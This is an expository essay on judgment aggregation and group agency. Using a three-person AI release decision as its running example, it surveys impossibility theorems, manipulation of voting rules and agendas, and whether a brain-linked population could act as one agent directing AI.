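We could let the group leave questions open but require it to accept whatever follows from its judgments. Peter Gärdenfors showed in 2006 that on certain agendas this leaves only oligarchies, in which the group accepts exactly the statements that all members of a fixed subgroup, the oligarchs, accept. Dietrich and List later extended the result, as did Dokow and Holzman. If Ana and Ben are the oligarchs, the group accepts that the system is safe and has no view on the rest. If Ben and Cleo are the oligarchs, it accepts only "don't release".

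Each oligarch can veto a statement by rejecting it. A dictatorship is an oligarchy with one member. To treat everyone alike, the group would have to make everyone an oligarch. Ana, Ben and Cleo would then accept nothing again, and a population of billions would accept almost nothing, as under the single-objector rule. List suggests that bodies with a strong culture of consensus, such as the UN Security Council, may be willing to risk stalemate in return for consistency, though the Council has only 15 members.

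### A decision that every member opposes

Unlike a supermajority rule, the premise-based rule always gives an answer, and it gives reasons for it. But it has a serious drawback when a decision depends on three or more premises.

Suppose the group adds a third requirement for a release, that the developers could withdraw the system if something went wrong. Everyone's views on safety and benefits stay the same. Ben and Cleo think a withdrawal would work, but Ana doubts it.

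| | Safe enough | Benefits justify release | Could withdraw it | Release it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | no | no |
| Ben | yes | no | yes | no |
| Cleo | no | yes | yes | no |
| Premise-based rule | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Under this rule the group releases the system even though all three members now oppose the release, just as all three workers in the previous section opposed giving up their pay rise. This could not happen with only two premises, because at least one member would be in both majorities and would therefore favour a release.

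*The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational* (Nehring 2005) examines how generally such conflicts arise under rules where the group settles each premise separately, extra support never hurts a premise, and a unanimous view of a premise always prevails. If a decision requires all K of its premises, the group can avoid the conflict by accepting a premise only when it wins more than 1 − 1/K of the votes. For three premises that means more than two thirds, so in the example all three fail and the group doesn't release the system. The group then agrees with its members about the release, but it has rejected three premises that each had the support of two thirds of them. With ten premises, each would need more than 90 percent.

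Other decisions have no such remedy. Suppose a system has taken four safety tests and the group will release it if it passed at least two. Ana thinks it passed tests 1 and 4, Ben thinks 2 and 4, and Cleo thinks 3 and 4, so all three want to release it. But only test 4 passes by majority vote, so the group counts one pass and refuses. If the group instead counted a test as passed whenever at least one member thought so, it could make the opposite mistake. Suppose Ana saw a pass only on test 1, Ben only on test 2 and Cleo only on test 3. Each would oppose a release, but the group would count three passes and release the system.

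Nehring proved that for this kind of decision, every rule except dictatorship overrules a unanimous group in some case. The same is true of any decision that depends on five or more premises if no single premise is necessary or sufficient. He assumes that accepting another premise never counts against the decision. If some premises are necessary or sufficient and others are not, the group can avoid overruling a unanimous group only by giving at least one member a veto over some premise, or sole control of it.

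Combining estimates can lead to the same conflict. In one of Nehring's examples, two partners are considering an investment that pays back ten times its cost if two independent events both happen, and nothing otherwise. One partner gives the first event a 90 percent chance and the second 10 percent, and the other reverses these figures. Each puts the chance of success at 9 percent, just below the 10 percent needed to break even, so both want to decline. But their average estimate for each event is 50 percent, which gives a 25 percent chance of success, so they should invest. If they also averaged their estimates of overall success, they would get 9 percent, but their joint figures would no longer treat the events as independent, even though both partners believe they are.

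Nehring thinks the partners should decline, because it is their own money and neither wants to risk it. But if the two are trustees investing for a child, he thinks their own wishes carry no weight and their judgments serve only as information about the two events. Combining that information event by event may then be reasonable, even if it leads to a decision neither of them favours. A population directing AI would mostly be deciding about its own future, as the partners are, but it would be more like the trustees when a decision mainly affected people not yet born.

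His argument assumes that all the members know one another's judgments and have nothing left to discuss. A very good link between their minds might make this true. The group would then have no information that its members lacked, which would remove one possible excuse for overruling all of them.

### Disagreement that lines up

All these repairs are for groups whose members may disagree in any way, an assumption called universal domain. If we instead assume that disagreement follows a pattern, plain majority voting may be enough. One such pattern is unidimensional alignment, described in the previous section, in which the members can be lined up so that the supporters of each statement are all on one side of its opponents.

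List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, gives an example with five people who disagree even about how the questions are connected. Here it is with the release questions:

| | p: safe enough | q: benefits justify release | r: release it | Release exactly when p and q hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dev | no | yes | yes | no |
| Cleo | no | yes | no | yes |
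| Eli | no | no | no | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no | yes |
| Fay | yes | no | no | yes |
| Majority | no | no | no | yes |

The line might run from people who think the system is powerful, and therefore useful and dangerous, to people who think it is weak, and therefore useless and harmless. Dev would release a useful system even if it were unsafe, so he rejects the requirement the others accept.

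Eli stands in the middle, so he is in the majority on every question and the group adopts his whole judgment set. Eli isn't a dictator, because someone else could be in the middle if people changed their answers. List also proved that when a group lines up like this, majority voting is the only rule that satisfies anonymity, systematicity and collective rationality, apart from ties in groups with an even number of members.

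Ana, Ben and Cleo can't line up in the original example. If Ana stands in the middle, the two people who reject r are on either side of her. If Ben stands in the middle, the two who accept q are on either side of him, and if Cleo does, the two who accept p are on either side of her.

Dietrich and List describe a similar pattern for estimates, which they call comonotonicity. Of any two members, one must give estimates at least as high as the other's on every question. Suppose a pessimist expects 25 million workers producing 90,000 euros each, a moderate expects 28 million producing 100,000, and an optimist expects 30 million producing 110,000. The moderate is in the middle on workers, output per worker and GDP, which they put at 2,800 billion euros. The medians are therefore the moderate's own estimates, which are consistent with each other. The forecasters in the earlier example don't follow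 this pattern, because the one who expected the most workers also expected the lowest output per worker.

Shared data could produce enough agreement in simple cases. If new evidence convinced Ana, Ben and Cleo that the system was safe, the release would depend only on its benefits. The same people would then accept q and r, so the group could not contradict itself. But if a release required ten premises, the evidence would have to bring everyone to agree on nine of them to rule out contradiction in this way.

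Linked minds might go further. Nehring cites a well-known result by Robert Aumann from 1976, which implies that perfectly rational people can't knowingly go on disagreeing about a fact if they started from the same prior beliefs. People who could see one another's opinions directly might therefore converge. However, people start from different beliefs, and economists dispute whether rationality requires them to start from the same ones. The result also concerns only facts, not what people want. (A later section looks at whether discussion makes real groups more orderly.)

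A group that lines up can still be wrong, because the evidence its members share may be misleading. Dietrich and List proved that if people are more often well informed than misled on a question, a larger group's median is more reliable than a smaller group's, but its reliability stays below certainty no matter how many people join.

### Whether universal alignment is impossible

AI developers already combine conflicting judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training steers the model towards the answers they prefer. Mishra (2023) concludes in *AI Alignment and Social Choice* that this method can't align an AI with everyone's values by democratic means. The conclusion is based on Arrow's theorem and a result about private choices that the economist Amartya Sen published in 1970.

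Sen's example involves a prude, a lewd neighbour and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the neighbour read it. The neighbour would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each man decides about his own reading, then "nobody" beats "the prude", and "the neighbour" beats "nobody". But both men prefer "the prude" to "the neighbour", so the group's preferences form a cycle. Sen proved that no rule that works for all possible preferences can always respect unanimous preferences and also guarantee even two people a private choice of this kind.

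Mishra concludes that any model trained democratically will go against some private preferences, and recommends building models for narrower groups and requiring developers to disclose their voting rules. Sen's theorem holds, but Mishra's example doesn't produce a conflict. In it, two people rank three statements about a political party, and one ranking satisfies all the requirements.

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) agree that careless aggregation can produce cycles and contradictions, but argue that social choice theory also offers tools to prevent them. They say that avoiding dictators, oligarchs and vetoes requires weakening independence. For example, developers could ask a jury to rank a model's answers, combine the rankings using an openly chosen rule, and train the model on the result.

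The release example supports Conitzer and colleagues on this point. Premise-based and distance-based rules give consistent answers without giving any member special powers, except to break ties. The theorems that Mishra uses show that every rule lacks something we might want, but not that every rule is unacceptable. They still leave open which rule to use. Conitzer and colleagues describe 23 voters who rank options A, B and C. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Three methods that treat the voters equally and avoid this cycle pick different winners: C wins if options earn points based on the voters' rankings, A wins if the option with the fewest first places drops out and its votes transfer, and B wins if the group disregards the narrowest majority.

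People could also report how strongly they want things. Suppose Ana gives medicine 10 points, energy 5 and space travel 0. Ben gives space 10, medicine 9 and energy 0, and Cleo gives energy 10, space 2 and medicine 0. Their rankings form the cycle from the previous section, but adding the points gives a consistent order, with medicine at 19, energy at 15 and space at 12. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) develops this approach for AI. It assumes that each person's preferences amount to weights on a fixed list of features, which makes finding the behaviour with the highest total welfare a manageable optimization problem. Designers can also add limits on the harm to any person or group. Somebody still has to choose the features and decide how much each person counts. A brain interface might measure the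 strength of a desire better than a questionnaire does, but it would not show that 10 points from Ana equal 10 from Ben.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also study random dictatorship, in which the group picks one person by lot and follows that person's preferences. Ana, Ben and Cleo would then have a one-in-three chance of releasing the system, and their answers would always be consistent. But a population that picked a new person for every decision might release a system on Monday and withdraw it on Tuesday.

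*Representative Social Choice* (2024) models decisions based on a sample of people's answers. It reports positive and negative results and advises designers to manage the trade-offs explicitly.

In *Mission Impossible*, Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026) make a more recent impossibility argument that relies on a stricter standard. They call an AI universally aligned only if everything it might do is acceptable to every cultural or social group, and refusing to act doesn't count. No AI can meet this standard if no action is acceptable to all the groups. But this follows almost directly from the definition, which gives each group a veto, so it doesn't count against rules under which people accept that they will sometimes lose. The paper also includes a case that resembles the unanimous opposition in the three-premise example. If each of ten groups accepts only its own favourite action and the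 AI picks among the ten at random, every group finds its behaviour unacceptable nine times out of ten. Habib and colleagues conclude that developers should stop looking for one set of values and design fair procedures for handling disagreement, which is close to what Conitzer and colleagues want.

Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit propose relying on partial agreement, according to a student essay by aashishreddy, *Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Human Values*. An AI could follow society's preferences where there is broad consensus, such as on avoiding loss of life, and respect fundamental rights where there is not. Like a supermajority rule, this could stop an AI from doing what nearly everyone opposes, but it would not settle whether the AI should release the system that divides Ana, Ben and Cleo. The essay adds that relying on rights leads back to Sen's theorem.

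Mishra recommends building several AIs for different groups, an option Conitzer and colleagues also consider. This would reduce the need for agreement, but it would also move the proposal away from its single-agent version and towards its mutual-check version. Conitzer and colleagues warn that AIs with different goals might come into conflict.

A whole population's judgments can therefore be consistent if somebody has chosen a rule for combining them. Mishra observes that developers have no obvious way to agree on one. Ana, Ben and Cleo could vote on the rule, but if they looked ahead to the results, Ana would choose the premise-based rule, and Ben and Cleo would outvote her for the conclusion-based one.

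## How the choice of rule and questions can be manipulated

Ben and Cleo could outvote Ana on the choice of rule only because the three had already tacitly agreed to make that choice by majority. If Ana had written the group's procedure alone, she could have picked the premise-based rule, and the same answers would have led the group to release the system. Anyone who can pick the rule and knows roughly what people think can therefore often determine the decision.

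Voting on the rule only moves the problem back a step, because that vote also needs a rule. In a 1962 book about constitutions, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock wrote that even if a group has a special rule for constitutional choices, we can still ask, "How is the rule itself chosen?" According to Barbera and Jackson's *Choosing How to Choose* (2000), Buchanan and Tullock then sidestepped the question and concentrated on unanimous consent. Unanimous consent would end the regress, but billions of people are unlikely to all agree on any voting rule.

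### Rules that survive a vote on themselves

Barbera and Jackson looked for where the regress could stop. They call a rule self-stable if a group voting under it would not vote to replace it. They study quota rules, under which a proposal passes if at least a certain number of people support it, and otherwise nothing changes. People don't yet know which proposals will come up, but each knows how likely they are to favour change and wants the quota that will put them on the winning side most often.

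In one of their examples, a group has ten members. Six are enthusiasts, who each have a 99 percent chance of favouring any change, and four are sceptics, who each have a 1 percent chance. The enthusiasts' ideal quota is four. If exactly four people favour a proposal, they are almost certainly all enthusiasts, so each enthusiast has nearly a two-in-three chance of being one of them. If only three people favour it, that chance is just under a half, so an enthusiast would rather it failed. By similar reasoning, the sceptics' ideal quota is eight.

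A simple majority of this group is six votes, and that rule would not last because the six enthusiasts want to lower the quota to four and have the votes to do it. A quota of four would not last either, because the four sceptics could then raise it. A quota of eight is self-stable, since only the enthusiasts want to change it and they are two votes short. Seven is also self-stable, since six people want a lower quota and four want a higher one, and neither camp has seven votes. The group can therefore settle only on rules under which the enthusiasts need at least one sceptic's vote to pass anything.

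Some groups have no self-stable quota. In another example, three of five people want a quota of two, one wants three and one wants four. If the quota is three, the first three people lower it to two. The other two then have enough votes to raise it back to three, and this can go on forever.

Simple majority is self-stable when everyone is equally likely to favour change. It is also stable in any group if changing it requires unanimity. Among billions of people, however, requiring unanimity would make the rule practically permanent, along with any advantage it gave its author. An author who arranged this on purpose would have achieved capture, which means gaining lasting control of a group's decisions through its procedure, without persuading its members that the decisions are good.

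A rule that is easier to amend gives less protection. Until 2000, school bonds in California needed a two-thirds vote, but a simple majority could change that requirement through a ballot initiative. That year, Proposition 39 passed with 53.4 percent of the vote and lowered the threshold to 55 percent.

Gafni (2025), in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, doubts that a separate amendment rule offers much protection. Whoever controls ordinary votes usually controls budgets, appointments and emergency powers, and can use them to make the amendment rule ineffective in practice. Gafni is particularly interested in organizations whose members vote through software on a blockchain, which rarely have separate amendment rules.

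Gafni also allows rules that give some people more power than others, which Barbera and Jackson exclude. Suppose everyone is equally likely to be for or against any proposal, independently of everyone else, and people who would neither gain nor lose from a new rule may vote for it. Gafni proved that, among rules under which extra support never hurts a proposal and a unanimous group gets its way, only dictatorship is then sure to survive.

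A group that uses majority rule might vote its way into a dictatorship. If Ana, Ben and Cleo are each equally likely to be for or against any proposal, independently of one another, each gets their way three times out of four, because a member loses only when both of the others disagree with them. Suppose a new rule would let Ana or Ben pass any proposal alone. Ana would always win when she was in favour and half the time when she was against, so she would still get her way three times out of four. The same is true of Ben. Since neither would get their way less often, both might vote for the new rule, and two votes are enough to adopt it. Ana could then pass a proposal that makes her a dictator.

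These voters don't look ahead. Ben would have refused the first step if he had foreseen the second. Gafni separately considers voters who do look ahead. For every reasonable rule, some beliefs about future proposals would lead people to keep it.

We could also test a rule by asking whether it would pick itself from a list of rules. Koray and Slinko's *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions* describes 19 voters who rank four options, and four well-known voting rules that each produce a different winner. If the voters rank the rules by the winners they produce, and then use any one of the four to choose among them, that rule wins, so the test would approve whichever of the four the group already had.

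It is much harder for a rule to pick itself in every possible case. Semih Koray proved in 2000 that, among rules that treat all options alike and respect unanimous preferences, only dictatorships do so when there are at least three options. Koray and Slinko object that this test includes rival rules that no society would consider, so they admit only rivals that never choose an option when everyone prefers the same alternative to it. If the rule itself must also meet this standard, the only rules that pass are dictatorships and rules that choose, from the options this standard allows, the one a particular person likes least.

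### False answers

Suppose that Ana, Ben and Cleo have agreed on the premise-based rule, under which their honest answers on safety (p) and benefits (q) lead to a release. Ben, who answered yes, no, no, opposes the release. He can stop it by falsely saying that the system is unsafe, because he and Cleo then outvote Ana on p. Cleo could do the same by falsely denying q.

Dietrich and List worked through the same pattern of votes in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007), using a university committee that decides whether a candidate deserves tenure. Whether someone in Ben's position would lie depends on what he wants. If he cares most about the group reaching the right view on each premise, the premise-based rule gives him no reason to lie, because lying about safety only makes things worse for him.

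If he cares only about the release, no other vote serves him better than denying both premises, and the same is true for Cleo. The group then rejects p and q and doesn't release the system, as it would have under the conclusion-based rule. Dietrich and List proved that when people care only about the conclusion and vote this way, the two rules always lead to the same conclusion. But under the premise-based rule, the group now officially holds that the system is unsafe and not useful enough, although on each point most members believe the opposite. An AI that relied on this record when planning the next version would be misinformed about what people think.

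Lying can also do some good. In the earlier example with three premises, the premise-based rule released a system even though all three members opposed the release. Each premise had exactly two supporters, so any one member could have prevented the release by falsely rejecting one.

Dietrich and List show in their 2026 paper that the problem extends well beyond this rule. By their definition, a member has an opportunity to manipulate if the group's answer to a question differs from the member's own, and the member can move it closer by misreporting their view on any of the questions. For example, if three people estimate a risk at 10, 20 and 30 percent, the average is 20. The third person can raise the average to 30, their true estimate, by reporting 60. The median would stay at 20 however high a number they reported.

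They proved that if a rule accepts every combination of consistent answers and never gives anyone such an opportunity, it must satisfy independence and reinforcement monotonicity. Reinforcement monotonicity means that the group's answers don't change when a member adopts them. Without independence, the group's answer to one question can depend on what people say about another, and someone can exploit this by lying about the other question, as Ben did.

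Most ways of making a group consistent give up independence, as the previous section showed, and this leaves them open to manipulation. Under Dietrich and List's impossibility theorem, described earlier, no rule can meet all six of the theorem's conditions when three or more questions are connected in certain ways. Immunity to manipulation requires two of the six, so no rule for such questions can be immune and also satisfy the other four: universal domain, collective rationality, anonymity and pairwise neutrality.

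The 2007 paper contains an earlier result of this kind for yes-or-no questions. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Cleo also vote on whether a release requires both safety and benefits. Dietrich and List proved that on agendas like this one, dictatorships are the only rules that are immune to manipulation, always give complete and consistent answers, and can accept or reject each statement depending on the votes.

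The conclusion-based rule and supermajority rules are immune to manipulation, and so is the single-objector rule if everyone agrees on what a release requires. A group that uses one of these rules has to accept its drawbacks.

Dietrich and List caution that people may not take the opportunities they have to manipulate. Whether they do depends on how much they know about other people's answers, and on whether they care about telling the truth as well as about the result. Augmentation could easily change what they know. Ben needs to know that his answer on p will change the result, and he would learn this from an interface that shared everyone's opinions instantly. The proposal also assumes that each person's AI does what that person wants. If Ben's AI voted for him and all he wanted was to stop the release, it would deny p. An interface that read beliefs directly could make lying harder, provided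 that nobody had tampered with it.

In a large population, one false answer would rarely change the result, but coordinated false answers from a group could. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) calls this group manipulation. In the earlier group of 100 people, 70 accepted p, including 30 in Ben's camp. If 21 of those 30 agree to deny p, support for p falls to 49, and the premise-based rule no longer leads to a release.

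### Choosing and ordering the questions

Whoever chooses the questions can change a group's conclusion even if every member votes honestly. Dietrich (2016), in *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, gives the example of a central bank whose board decides by majority vote. The chair wants the board to conclude that prices will rise, but knows that two of its three members disagree. So the chair replaces that question with two others: whether the economy will grow, and whether growth would lead to inflation. One of the two members who disagree expects growth but doesn't think it would lead to inflation. The other thinks it would, but doesn't expect growth. The third member says yes to both questions, so the board answers yes to each by two votes to one, and the two answers together imply that prices will rise.

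The same manipulation works on Ana, Ben and Cleo. Someone who wants the system released can ask them only whether it is safe enough and whether its benefits are large enough. Someone who wants to stop the release can ask only whether they should release it, or can merge the two premises into one question, "Is the system both safe enough and useful enough?" Ben and Cleo would say no, although the group would approve both parts if it voted on them separately. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* calls this merging a bundling attack.

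Dietrich investigated which rules could prevent such manipulation and found that independence is necessary here too. Without it, adding or removing one question may change the group's answer to another. But independence doesn't protect answers that the group only implies, like the bank's conclusion about inflation. On any agenda with more than one issue, the only rules that protect all such answers are dictatorships and rules that give the same result however people vote.

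A more modest aim would be to protect the answers to questions that stay on the agenda, plus any implied answers that every member shares. If the group adopts any judgment set that all its members share, then on almost all agendas, including the one in the release example, only a dictatorship achieves even this. The single-objector rule satisfies independence, but it doesn't protect implied answers that every member shares. Ana, Ben and Cleo all believe that the system is at least one of safe enough and useful enough, but under this rule the group rejects both.

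An agenda is harder to manipulate if its questions form a scale. Suppose a group must judge whether the yearly chance of a serious accident is below 1 percent, below 2 percent, below 3 percent and so on. Each person's answers amount to a single cut-off, and majority voting gives the group the cut-off of the person in the middle. Some decisions about AI could take this form, but a decision that weighs safety against benefits does not.

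Dietrich assumes that people's opinions don't depend on which questions they are asked, and points out that there would be more ways to manipulate them if they did. A question writer could then change people's individual answers as well as how those answers combine.

Even if the questions are fixed, the order may not be. Under the sequential priority rule from the previous section, three of the possible orders give three different outcomes:

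| Order of voting | p: safe enough | q: benefits justify release | r: release it | Same judgment set as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p, q, r | yes | yes | yes (implied) | Ana |
| p, r, q | yes | no (implied) | no | Ben |
| q, r, p | no (implied) | yes | no | Cleo |

Every vote here is an honest majority vote. In the first two rows, the group starts by agreeing that the system is safe enough. Whether it then releases the system depends only on which question comes next.

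Order matters in the same way when the group's preferences form a cycle. In the earlier example, majorities preferred medicine to energy, energy to space travel, and space travel to medicine. If the group first compares two projects and then compares the winner with the third, the third project always wins. Whoever sets the order can therefore make any of the three projects win by putting it last.

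*Agenda manipulation-proofness, stalemates, and redundant elicitation in preference aggregation* (2022) separates control over an agenda's content from control over its structure, such as the order of votes. If a rule always gives the group a complete ranking without cycles, structure hardly matters, because the top option wins in any order. But someone could still manipulate the content by adding or removing options.

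A population that directed AI through implants would face far more possible questions than anyone could answer. Someone would have to choose which questions to ask, how to word them and in what order to put them, probably the interface operator or an AI working for it. People who answered questions every few minutes would have less chance than ordinary voters to notice that a question was missing and campaign to add it.

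### Weighing how strongly people feel

Rules that count how strongly people feel, like the points in the previous section, need a common scale. Otherwise, people could gain influence just by using larger numbers. One method is to rescale the scores so that each person's have the same variance, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average, and then choose the option with the highest total.

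A forum post, *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, argues that if an AI used this method, one very unusual person could outvote billions. In its example, Bob wants only one outcome and considers all others equally worthless. Most people would be happy with many outcomes and unhappy with many others. Because Bob's scores are the same for every option but one, equalizing the variance makes that one score enormous.

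For example, suppose there are 100 options, and Bob gives his favourite a score of 1 and the other 99 a score of 0. The variance of his scores is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, so the standard deviation is about 0.0995. Dividing his scores by the standard deviation sets their variance to 1, and his favourite then scores about 10.05 points higher than every other option. A moderate person who gives 50 options a score of 1 and the other 50 a score of 0 has a standard deviation of 0.5, so after rescaling, a good option scores only 2 points higher than a bad one.

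Suppose that five moderates all consider Bob's favourite bad and all like some other option. Choosing the other option gains them 10 points in total, but it costs Bob 10.05, so Bob wins. A sixth moderate would be enough to defeat him. His influence grows roughly with the square root of the number of options:

| Number of options | Value of Bob's favourite to him | Value of a good option to each moderate | Moderates Bob can outvote |
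|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.33 | 2 | 1 |
| 100 | 10.05 | 2 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 100.005 | 2 | 50 |

To outvote eight billion moderates, Bob would need about 2.6 × 10²⁰ options. An advanced AI could plausibly have that many to choose from. The options in the post include designs for a successor AI that would give each person's delegate anywhere from zero to 10²⁰ votes. Varying the votes of two people's delegates alone would produce about 10⁴⁰ designs.

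The table also shows how someone could manipulate this rule by changing the list of options. Bob can outvote one moderate when there are 10 options. If an ally adds 90 slight variations on the options Bob dislikes, and the moderates still like half of the list, Bob can outvote five moderates.

Other people could copy Bob by pretending to care about only one option. If everyone did so, each favourite would be worth the same number of points, and the rule would become an ordinary vote for first choices. An interface that measured desires directly might prevent this lying, but it wouldn't stop Bob, who isn't pretending, since the post assumes the AI knows exactly what everyone wants.

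This argument applies to only some of the rules that consider intensity. If we rescale scores so that each person's worst option is worth 0 and their best is worth 1, Bob's favourite is worth 1 point to him, and two moderates who prefer the same alternative can outvote him. But ignoring intensity altogether is also dangerous. The same post describes a united majority of 51 percent who would mildly enjoy seeing an AI hurt everyone else. The majority would get its way, however much the other 49 percent objected, under any rule that always picks an option that beats every other in a head-to-head vote.

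One option in the post is to make the majority less certain of winning. Delegates could negotiate knowing that a lottery would decide whose wishes prevailed if they failed to agree. This would give the majority a reason to compromise, but it would give everyone else one too. People who wanted to hurt others could then demand concessions in return for giving up their plans, and they could demand more if they wanted to do more harm.

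### Whether manipulation is too hard to compute

Manipulation might be less of a threat if working out which lie to tell were too difficult. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (Endriss, Grandi and Porello, 2014) analyses how much computation three tasks require: finding the group's judgments, deciding whether a member could gain by answering insincerely, and checking whether an agenda is safe, meaning that the group will be consistent whatever its members think. Researchers have also studied bribery, where the task is to find the fewest people whose answers someone must change to get a particular result. *Strategic Behavior in Judgment Aggregation* (Baumeister, Rothe and Selker, 2017) surveys work on this kind of behaviour.

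*Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation* (2021) reports that, for a family of rules based on egalitarian principles, finding the group's judgments and manipulating them are both very hard in general. It proposes tackling both problems with answer set programming, in which the user describes a problem as a set of logical rules and a general-purpose program searches for solutions.

Results of this kind usually concern the worst case, meaning that no known method is fast on every agenda and every set of answers. The cases that come up in practice may be much easier. Ben only has to count three votes to find his lie, and the camp of 30 only has to work out that 21 false answers are enough. An attacker also doesn't need the best possible manipulation, since bribing a thousand more people than necessary still works.

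Strong AI would help attackers find manipulations in large and complicated cases, and it would help defenders search for the same weaknesses in advance. But even with more computing power, defenders couldn't identify a lie from the votes alone, because Ben's false answer that the system is unsafe looks exactly like Cleo's honest one.

Choosing a rule that is hard to manipulate could backfire if its results are also hard to compute. People can check the result of a premise-based vote by counting the answers to each premise. But if computing the group's judgments required a powerful AI, most people would have to trust that AI, or whoever ran it, to tell them what the group had decided.

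## What philosophers require of a group before calling it an agent

A population might not be an agent even if its voting rule gives consistent answers and nobody has manipulated the rule. A railway timetable can also be consistent, but it has no goals and takes no actions.

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, sets three conditions for being an agent. An agent has states that represent how things are, which serve as its beliefs. It also has states that represent how it would like things to be, which serve as its goals, and it can act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in light of those beliefs. Someone who wants tea, believes there is some in the kitchen and goes to get it meets all three conditions. List thinks that many animals, some robots, and organized groups such as firms, courts and states meet them too, but the pedestrians who happen to be on a street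 do not.

List developed this theory of group agents with Philip Pettit, his co-author on the impossibility theorem. They also expect an agent to manage its beliefs and goals reasonably well, for example by dropping a belief when the evidence counts against it.

Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, gives the example of strangers on a beach who save a child from the water by forming a human chain. They act together for a shared goal, but nothing determines how they would have acted as a group if a raft had been available, or if the child had been stuck on a cliff instead. A company or a church, by contrast, has procedures for working out what to do in new situations, and these stay in place when its staff change.

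Eight billion people who voted through implants on whatever question came up would be more like the strangers on the beach. If an AI needed to know what humanity wanted on a question no vote had covered, it could only guess from what individuals thought. To be a group agent, the population would need lasting goals, a record of what it had accepted, and procedures for updating both. Somebody would have to design those procedures, even if implants carried the messages.

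Pettit also requires people to take part knowingly. A beehive or a flock of birds can behave like a single agent without any member intending it. Each bird might just head for any food it sees and stay close to its neighbours. Pettit assumes that humans can't form a group agent in this way, because we treat whatever a person contributes to a group as something they did and can answer for. But people need not take part freely. A worker who takes a job to avoid starving still knowingly plays a part in the company.

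If implants detected people's preferences without their noticing and a computer turned those preferences into decisions, the population would fail Pettit's test, even if the decisions matched the preferences perfectly.

### Why the group must sometimes overrule its members

In *Group agency and supervenience*, List and Pettit argue from their theorem that a rational group's judgment on a statement can't generally depend only on what its members think about that statement. The group's judgments still come from its members' contributions taken together, but they need not match the members' opinions on each question.

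Pettit calls the resulting choice the discursive dilemma. A group can follow the majority of its members on every question and risk contradicting itself, or it can keep its answers consistent and sometimes overrule most of its members. Any consistent position for Ana, Ben and Cleo's group must reverse at least one of their three majority judgments, so the group will then hold a view that two of them reject.

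A group can even hold a view that all its members reject. The three worker-owners who voted on a guard against electrocution all opposed giving up their pay rise, but their company would decide to give it up under a premise-based rule. Pettit (2003) uses this case in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* to argue that a group can be an agent distinct from its members.

Pettit says that such a group "collectivizes reason", meaning that it applies the demand for consistency to its own record over time instead of leaving consistency to each member. A group with a purpose has to make judgments about how to pursue it, and as these accumulate, they eventually imply an answer to a new question. This happened to the political party that had already voted on taxes and defence. If the party takes a fresh vote on other spending anyway, the result may contradict its earlier votes.

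Pettit argues that a group must mostly avoid contradicting itself, because actions based on contradictory judgments can't all serve the same purpose. A political party that often contradicted itself would also be ridiculed. It can't always drop an old commitment to stay consistent either, because nobody could rely on a party that did. So it must often accept what its past judgments imply, even when a majority of its members now disagree with the result.

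Brain interfaces could help by keeping a complete record of the group's votes and immediately flagging any that conflict. But people would also have to accept being bound by earlier votes, which might be harder if they could vote again at any moment just by thinking.

Pettit suggests a procedure for groups that want to stay close to their members' views. The group votes on each question and checks the result against what it has already accepted. If the new judgment clashes with earlier ones, the members discuss which to give up. Ana, Ben and Cleo would accept that the system is safe enough and that its benefits justify a release, then find a clash when they voted against releasing it. They could then revise any of the three judgments. If nobody gave way, they would fail as a group and might have to disband.

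Eight billion people can't have that discussion in an afternoon the way three people can. Pettit allows a group to delegate the checking, or even the choice of what to revise, to a committee. In a linked population, this job would probably go to the interface operator or an AI. Pettit maintains that the members of a group agent remain ultimately in charge, which is plausible if they can overrule or replace the committee.

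He is less sure what to call a group that follows a single spokesperson, as Thomas Hobbes described in the seventeenth century. It could be a group agent organized around a dictator, or the dictator could be the only agent, with many helpers. An interface operator who always chose which of the population's judgments to drop could also be seen as such a dictator.

Pettit's last element is the ability to make commitments. When a group's authorized voice states what the group intends, the statement makes this the group's intention, so the group can't excuse itself later by saying it misread its own mind. It can also promise not to change its mind, if a reputation for keeping its word is valuable enough. *How to Tell if a Group Is an Agent* argues that, in practice, only a group's dealings with others can establish that it is an agent.

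Suppose a linked population promised a developer that it would keep a system running for ten years if the developer built in costly safeguards. The developer would have little reason to believe the promise if members could reverse the decision a minute later. To make credible promises, the population would need rules that limited when it could vote again.

Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, asks how a group agent can begin, a problem that would be worse for a large population. On Pettit's theory, individuals become a group agent by undertaking to reason as a group, but it seems that only an agent can undertake anything. One possible answer is that each individual separately agrees to follow a procedure that some of them have proposed. That works for a club with a dozen founders, but in a population of billions, a few people would write the procedure and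 everyone else would join later. Those few would have a great deal of power over what kind of agent the population became.

Moen doubts that treating groups as agents helps us predict what they do, and argues that List and Pettit underestimate how strategically members behave. Ben's lie about safety, for example, would leave the group officially believing that the system was unsafe. An observer who took this belief seriously might expect the group to pay for more safety research, but someone who knew what Ben wanted would expect him to vote against the research too if it made a release more likely. The objection is weaker where members have little to gain by lying, but people deciding what a powerful AI should do would often have a lot to gain.

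### Decision structures, shared projects and joint action

In 1979, the philosopher Peter French described what he called an organization's internal decision structure. Pettit says this corresponds broadly to the organizational structure in his and List's theory. In a company, for instance, rules settle who may decide what, and whose approval turns an employee's proposal into the company's decision. A network of brain interfaces would not supply such rules, because it could carry everyone's signals to everyone else without settling which signals amounted to a decision. A population could gain a decision structure by adding these rules, with or without implants, but the structure would not guarantee that its decisions were consistent.

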